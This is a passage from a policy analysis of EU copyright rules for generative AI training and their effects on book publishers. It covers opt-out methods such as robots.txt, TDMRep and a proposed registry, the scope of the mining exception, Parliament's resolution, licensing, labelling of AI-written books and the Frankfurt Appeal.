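COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, agreed with rightsholders on opt-outs. It wanted a firm commitment to honour every standardised opt-out method, including future ones, and considered robots.txt unsuitable for works that reach the public through other companies' platforms. It disagreed with rightsholders on outputs. An early draft would in effect have required filters on what AI systems produce. COMMUNIA considered the filters a risk to fundamental rights and welcomed their removal. The final Code requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and how they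 handle opt-outs, although publishing a summary of their copyright policy is optional. COMMUNIA therefore went too far in regretting that the Code had abandoned all commitments to public disclosure.

### Why robots.txt fits books poorly

A robots.txt file is a short text file at the top level of a website. The site's operator uses it to name crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and list the parts of the site they should not visit. For example, a publisher could bar OpenAI's GPTBot from its whole site while admitting a search engine's crawler. But the file works only if the company running the crawler chooses to follow it, and Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) complains that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected.

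Book publishers rarely put a whole novel on their own websites. A crawler is more likely to find the text on a library platform, a site that hosts uploaded documents, or a pirate site. The publisher cannot edit the robots.txt file on any of these sites, and a pirate has no reason to opt out on the publisher's behalf. CCIA's *AI and Copyright Opt out* (2025) argues that opting out through robots.txt already works, citing Reuters Institute research that found 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawler by late 2023. But newspapers publish their articles on their own sites, where they can edit the robots.txt file themselves.

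The January letter also raised the problem that robots.txt requires a site's operator to block each crawler by name. The operator has to keep up with new crawlers, and one may have copied the site before the operator hears of it. The coalition wanted the Code either to leave out robots.txt or to make clear that it was only one possible tool.

Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late October 2026 that they plan to support, by 2027, a few lines in robots.txt that refuse AI training by all crawlers at once, so that websites don't have to block them one by one. The proposal is not yet a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt specification, but Cooper thinks it could become one in practice. It would save publishers work on their own websites but would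 not affect copies of their books elsewhere.

### The TDM Reservation Protocol

Publishers had already developed an alternative, the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), in a community group of the web standards body W3C. One of the group's chairs, Giulia Marangoni, works for the Italian Publishers Association, a member of the federation. The protocol centres on a single value, which is 1 if the rightsholder reserves the right to mine a work and 0 if not. The publisher can place this value on its web server, in the code of a web page or inside an e-book file, and can add a link to a policy with contact details and licensing terms. For books, the e-book file is the most useful place, because the reservation stays with any copy uploaded to another site unless someone removes it.

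The Federation of European Publishers' *TDM opt-out protocol* reports on a webinar that the federation organised on 5 June with the Italian association and EDRLab, a digital publishing laboratory. The webinar was most likely in 2023, because the notice links to the protocol's 2022 version and W3C (2025) gives a newer one, dated 10 May 2024. The federation called the protocol "ready to use" and encouraged publishers to adopt it so that "it may become a de facto standard".

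That strategy suits the final Code, which requires signatories to obey an opt-out method that has no formal status if it is technically workable, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed on by stakeholders. But the last condition gives developers a say in which opt-outs they have to obey. The directive has no such condition and lets rightsholders reserve their rights in any "appropriate manner". The Code leaves that right intact, so a publisher could still rely in court on a method that is not on an agreed list.

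### The search for accepted methods

The Commission has been trying to reach that general agreement since December 2025. From 1 December to 23 January 2026, it consulted on how workable and how common the various opt-out methods are, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. The consultation covered seven candidates besides robots.txt, including TDMRep, methods that attach information to image or media files, and a "do not train" registry run by the company Spawning. The Commission intends to publish a list of accepted methods and, as the law firm CMS notes, to update it at least every two years.

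The first workshop, on 2 June 2026, produced disagreement on all sides, and the Commission postponed the second, according to Boniface de Champris of CCIA in *Copyright & AI* (2026). De Champris also objects that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops. Developers could still take part, however, because the Commission planned to invite every signatory of the Code by default, as the Society for Computers and Law reported.

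De Champris considers none of the seven methods fit for purpose and wants the Commission to rely on bodies such as the IETF. De Champris argues that TDMRep is redundant and lacks balanced governance, and that information attached to files is unreliable because people can alter it, websites routinely remove it, and it does not prove who owns the work. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, adds that reported adoption of TDMRep is below 3% and that the protocol allows only a blanket yes or no.

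TDMRep is not an official W3C standard, and a pirate can easily delete a reservation from an e-book, but neither fact justifies a developer ignoring a reservation that is still there. The adoption figure is also a poor measure of use in the book trade. The W3C presentation lists major trade and academic publishers and e-book distributors among the users, and the Code calls for considering different cultural sectors when judging whether a method is widespread.

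A registry might suit books better than either method. The Commission ordered a feasibility study in 2025 and published it in July 2026. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study found an EU-wide registry technically feasible and proposed a trial of a central search tool linked to industry or national registers. The registry would use digital fingerprints, which are codes that software calculates from the content of a work. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* explains that a fingerprint stays the same when someone renames the file or converts it to another format, and that it also identifies near-identical copies. This gives it an advantage over the ISBN, which identifies a particular edition.

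A publisher could therefore register a novel once, and a developer could recognise the text wherever it appeared, even without metadata. A translation would presumably need its own entry. The registry would not decide who owns a work or sell licences, and rightsholders could still use other opt-out methods. Creative Commons, which often disagrees with publishers about access to works, also wants an EU registry.

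Academic publishers are more doubtful. Their association, STM, signed both the January letter and the March statement. STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* warns that the system would be expensive to build and maintain and would not resolve concerns about whether AI companies comply.

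## What does the federation want on exceptions, licensing and labelling?

The Code of Practice's commitments on opt-outs assume that the exception for text and data mining (TDM) in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive covers the training of generative AI. If it does not, a developer needs permission for every protected book, whether or not the publisher has opted out. The European Commission is reviewing the directive, so publishers can argue for changes that the AI Act did not make.

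### Does the mining exception cover AI training?

Statements by the Federation of European Publishers imply that the text and data mining exception covers at least part of AI training. In June 2023 the federation described the opt-out from text and data mining as part of the copyright law that AI developers must respect. When the member states approved the AI Act in February 2024, it again listed the opt-out among the existing rules and added that these rules supported licensing. Rightsholders only need to opt out of uses that an exception would otherwise allow, but the federation did not say in either statement how much of the training process the exception covers. Its March 2026 release does not mention the exception, which is not enough to show that its position has changed.

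The federation has been more openly wary of new exceptions. In February 2025 it joined a submission in which the International Publishers Association raised concerns about a possible new exception for AI in British law (IPA, 2025).

Scholars disagree about how much of AI training the existing TDM exception covers. Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul* (2025) summarises a study for the Parliament, which concluded that large-scale AI training goes far beyond what the TDM exceptions allow. The European Copyright Society (ECS, 2025), a group of copyright scholars, argued that legislators in 2019 could not fully anticipate generative AI, and that the exception can cover some training operations but not every stage from compiling a dataset to producing an output.

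On the other side, the European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE, 2025) relies on the directive's wide definition of mining and on recital 105 of the AI Act, which applies the opt-out to general-purpose models. Microsoft convened the alliance in 2017, and its members include software companies and research libraries. An Italian law of September 2025, cited by the consumer organisation Euroconsumers (2026), follows the same lines. It permits mining by AI models, including generative ones, within the limits of the existing exceptions.

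The question reached the EU's Court of Justice through a Hungarian case in which Like Company, a press publisher, objects that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles to answer users' queries. A Budapest court referred four questions, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges before they rule, recommended that they leave those two unanswered. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers. He therefore considered both questions hypothetical and inadmissible.

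Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of these views were provisional. In Szpunar's view, training a language model involves reproducing the works. The Advocate General then interpreted the TDM exception by its wording, context and purpose, and checked the result against the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightsholder. Szpunar concluded that the test does not call for a different interpretation. Since the test can only narrow an exception, this suggests that the Advocate General reads Article 4 as covering training.

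An opinion does not bind the Court, which was still considering the case at the end of November (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*). If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they may not settle the scope of Article 4. That would be awkward for the European Commission, which told Parliament that the Court would interpret the article in this case.

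The scope of the exception matters most for lawfully accessible books whose publishers never opted out. A publisher that has validly opted out can object to mining however broadly the exception is read, and so can one whose book the developer took from a pirate site.

### Parliament's resolution and the Commission's reply

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI, drafted by the German conservative Axel Voss. It passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026). The resolution does not bind the Commission, but the Commission must reply to it. The table compares the main requests in the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) with the answers.

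| Subject | Parliament's request | Commission's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Full transparency, which a recital defines as an itemised list of protected works | Defends the template; will explore additional mechanisms |
| Opt-outs | Assess a central list run by the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) | Was completing a study of a registry |
| Licensing | Voluntary collective licences by sector, with a right to refuse | Will explore measures that help parties conclude licences and take account of a work's market value |
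| Past use | Examine how developers could pay for works they have already used | No specific answer |
| Lawsuits | A rebuttable presumption of use; developers that lose pay the legal costs | Will investigate ways to strengthen rightsholders' enforcement position; does not mention a presumption |
| Training abroad | Apply EU copyright law wherever training takes place, and bar models that break it | No specific answer |
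| Labelling | Clear labels on purely AI-generated content | Refers to the AI Act and a planned code of practice |

Parliament softened the text before the vote. In September 2025, EARE criticised a draft that excluded generative AI training from the existing exception, called for an immediate duty to pay, and contained a presumption that developers could not rebut. In the adopted resolution, Parliament only notes "ambiguities" in how the directive applies to training and asks the Commission to examine whether payment for past use is possible.

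The Federation of European Publishers "welcomed" Parliament's AI Act vote in 2023 and the member states' vote in 2024, but it only "notes" the resolution, under a headline asking for "less good sentiments and more enforcement". It did not object to the content, and it praised the passages on transparency, the right to refuse a licence and the presumption of use. It complained that the AI Act had done little about secrecy, because the requirements were too weak and nobody was enforcing them. Another resolution without legal force could not change that, and the AI Office did not gain its enforcement powers until August.

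Sonia Draga, then the federation's president, called on the Commission and member states "to actually enforce the law" and to give publishers the tools to enforce their own rights. The second request matters more for copyright because publishers have to prove infringement in court themselves.

### How a presumption of use would work in court

To win a case today, the publisher in the earlier example, whose novel was available on its own website and on a pirate site, has to show that the developer copied the novel. The training summary would not prove this.

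Under Parliament's proposal, the publisher would have to show that it holds the rights, that the developer put the model on the EU market, and that the developer had not fully met its transparency obligations. The court would then presume that the developer had used the novel for training or for answering users' queries. The developer could rebut this, for instance with records of its training data that do not include the novel. If the publisher won, with or without the presumption, the developer would pay the publisher's reasonable legal costs.

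Proving that a developer used a work would not always prove infringement. In this example, the developer could admit using the novel but claim to have copied it from the publisher's website, and the case would then depend on whether the publisher had opted out. Parliament asked for a presumption that developers have used a work, not that they obtained it illegally, but it also wrote in one recital that the presumption should trigger the legal consequences of infringement. A future law would have to make clear whether it presumed only use or also infringement.

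Legislation would also have to define what triggers the presumption. The Federation of European Publishers says it applies "whenever an AI company fails to be transparent on its training data". If completing the current template were enough, a developer could avoid the presumption with a form that names no books. Parliament instead tied the presumption to the fuller transparency it wants, so a developer who completed the current template could still face the presumption.

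EARE calls an itemised list neither proportionate nor practical, and warned that the presumption would deter researchers and small developers who lack the resources to comply fully. It also objected that an innocent developer could not defend itself. Parliament resolved this by making the presumption rebuttable, but the developer would still bear the cost of a defence. A developer that has kept its data and can search it can find a complete novel fairly easily by looking for a few distinctive sentences. A law could reduce the burden on small developers by accepting such a search as sufficient proof.

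The federation also suggested exploring statutory damages against "mass copyright infringers", which are sums set by law that a court can award without proof of loss. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed, which gives developers a strong reason to settle. In the EU, the 2004 enforcement directive bases damages on the harm suffered, or allows a lump sum of at least the licence fee. For a single novel, that fee may be small compared with the cost of a lawsuit. Statutory damages would deter developers more, but a fixed sum multiplied by millions of books could ruin a company whose copying caused far less harm.

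The Federation of European Publishers also raised the idea of new duties for platforms that help developers train AI or help sellers market AI output. It did not name any platforms, but they could include online bookshops and sites that host training datasets. Duties on the dataset sites would partly make up for the lack of a measure on third-party data in the Code of Practice.

### Licensing and the right to refuse

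The Federation of European Publishers sees "room for an AI licensing market" but insists that rightsholders may refuse to license and that no single or mandatory model can suit everyone. Copyright normally lets a publisher refuse permission to use a book. Under a mandatory licence, the publisher could only claim payment, probably at a rate it did not choose. The licence would also weaken the publisher in negotiations, because a developer that can use the book anyway has little reason to offer more than the standard rate.

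The European Parliament largely agreed with the federation. It wanted rightsholders to decide whether to license their works and at what price, and it opposed a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. It also recognised that works differ in value. A developer building a medical assistant, for example, would presumably pay much more for a medical textbook than for an old novel of the same length.

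However, a voluntary market may do little for small publishers. Developers have good reason to approach a large group with thousands of titles, but much less to approach a house that issues ten books a year in Slovenian. A mandatory scheme could pay both. Parliament's alternative is voluntary collective licensing, in which an organisation negotiates for many rightsholders at once. Parliament asked the Commission to make such agreements accessible to individual creators and smaller firms. The federation's objection to mandatory licences does not rule this out, provided that publishers can stay outside the scheme.

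The technology industry opposes this approach altogether. CCIA Europe argued that Parliament's report would impose a "compliance tax" on companies in many sectors. It said the existing exception strikes a balance because developers can train on publicly available material unless rightsholders opt out. It warned that start-ups could not negotiate complex licences with major publishers and would be priced out of the market.

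This does not quite match the resolution Parliament adopted, which encouraged developers to seek licences for training but demanded express consent only for uses beyond training, such as a chatbot that retrieves news articles. The point about start-ups is stronger. Large developers can afford lawyers and advance payments, so individual licensing could protect from competition the companies that publishers most often criticise. A standard licence at a standard price might be cheapest for a start-up, but publishers would lose control over their works if the law made it compulsory.

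Research bodies do not all share the industry's position. EARE feared that payment duties would make datasets more expensive and might apply to research partnerships between universities and companies. But ALLEA, the federation of European academies, argued that lawmakers should distinguish scientific mining from the training of generative models, and asked them to preserve and possibly improve the research exception in Article 3. Publishers could accept this request without giving up their claims against commercial developers. Parliament also asked the Commission not to restrict scientific research.

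### "Fake books" and labels

The federation's warnings about AI-written books have grown stronger. In 2023 it feared that consumers could mistake AI-generated content for the work of a human author. By early 2024 it was describing a market flooded with such content, and in March 2026 it claimed that "fake books" had overtaken online bookselling.

Article 50 of the AI Act covers labelling but does little about this problem. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the output, including text, in a machine-readable way that makes it detectable as artificial. The European Commission notes that this applies as far as is technically feasible. A customer in an online bookshop does not see such a mark, and it may not survive if somebody rewrites the text.

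Whoever uses the system is responsible for making a visible disclosure. For text, the duty applies only to material published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for the publication. Elizabeth Crossick of the publishing group RELX mentioned this exception at the 2026 Frankfurt Book Fair (Dupuy, 2026, *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*).

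An AI-written romance would usually need no visible label, because it does not inform the public about a matter of public interest. An AI-written guide to vaccines probably would, unless the person selling it had reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility. Article 50 also does not require the bookshop to check. The duties on platforms that the federation suggests would fill this gap. Parliament similarly wanted platforms that offer creative content to detect AI-generated material and point it out to users.

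The exception for editorial control is useful to members of the Federation of European Publishers, who also use AI. The federation expects AI to bring the book trade "new insights" as well as gains in production and distribution. It called for "proportionate" transparency when AI is deployed, which is less demanding than the detailed list of training works it wanted from developers. There is a reasonable case for asking less of deployers, since a publisher that uses AI to check a manuscript has not misled anyone about who wrote it. But a stricter labelling rule would have to distinguish that publisher from a seller who generates a whole book and glances through it. Parliament limited its request to "purely" AI-generated content, which would exempt the publisher but might also exempt the seller after a few edits.

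### The copyright review and the Frankfurt Appeal

The European Commission has promised to examine the effect of the text and data mining exceptions and whether copyright law needs adjustments or additional measures. In response to its call for evidence, Euroconsumers warned against "restrictive rollbacks" of the current balance, while publishers demanded more disclosure and stronger enforcement.

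The most prominent recent demand from book publishers is the Frankfurt Appeal, issued on 6 October 2026 at the opening of the Frankfurt Book Fair. It came from a member of the federation, the German publishers' and booksellers' association (Börsenverein), rather than from the federation itself. Börsenblatt's *Auftakt der Frankfurter Buchmesse* (2026) reported that more than 100 publishing houses supported the appeal at its launch. Three days later, The Village Україна's *Понад 150 видавців вимагають від ЄС зобов'язати розробників ШІ розкривати дані* (2026) put the number above 150.

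The signatories want the EU to make developers disclose the works they train on. According to The Village Україна's summary, they argue that developers could technically do this but choose not to, and often ignore explicit refusals. Without the information, publishers cannot prove infringement, and most cannot afford to gather evidence and fight long lawsuits against the largest technology companies. The federation gives much the same reasons for a presumption of use.

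According to Dupuy, the Appeal asks policymakers to make existing rules effective before adding new ones. EARE has also asked the EU to apply existing law properly first, but by this it means that researchers and developers should be able to rely on the mining exceptions. For publishers, making existing rights effective may require new rules, such as a duty to name individual works. Crossick, who cited the Appeal, also called for stricter upfront rules and liability provisions, because lawsuits come only after developers have taken the content.

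Governments have since also pressed for legislation. On 17 November, Euronews' *'Time for action'* (2026) reported that Germany and ten other EU countries were urging the Commission to propose new copyright rules for AI. Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 15 by the culture ministers' meeting on 20 November, including France, Poland and Spain. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) put the number at 13 on 3 December. The states want fair payment for rightsholders whose works AI companies use. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, also called for more transparency, better enforcement and continued lawful access to protected works for developers.

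Mills reports that Germany followed this with a more specific paper on 27 November. Under its proposals, developers would pay when AI-generated content competes directly with human work. Rightsholders who allow unrestricted training would receive royalties through collecting societies, and those who opt out could negotiate their own licences. The opt-out route is close to what the federation wants, as long as publishers can also refuse every offer. Basing payment on output might also spare publishers from proving which books a developer copied. But the paper does not explain how to calculate the fees or who would decide whether an AI-written novel competes with a human one. The Commission is expected to publish draft legislation in the first half of 2027, and Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate it.
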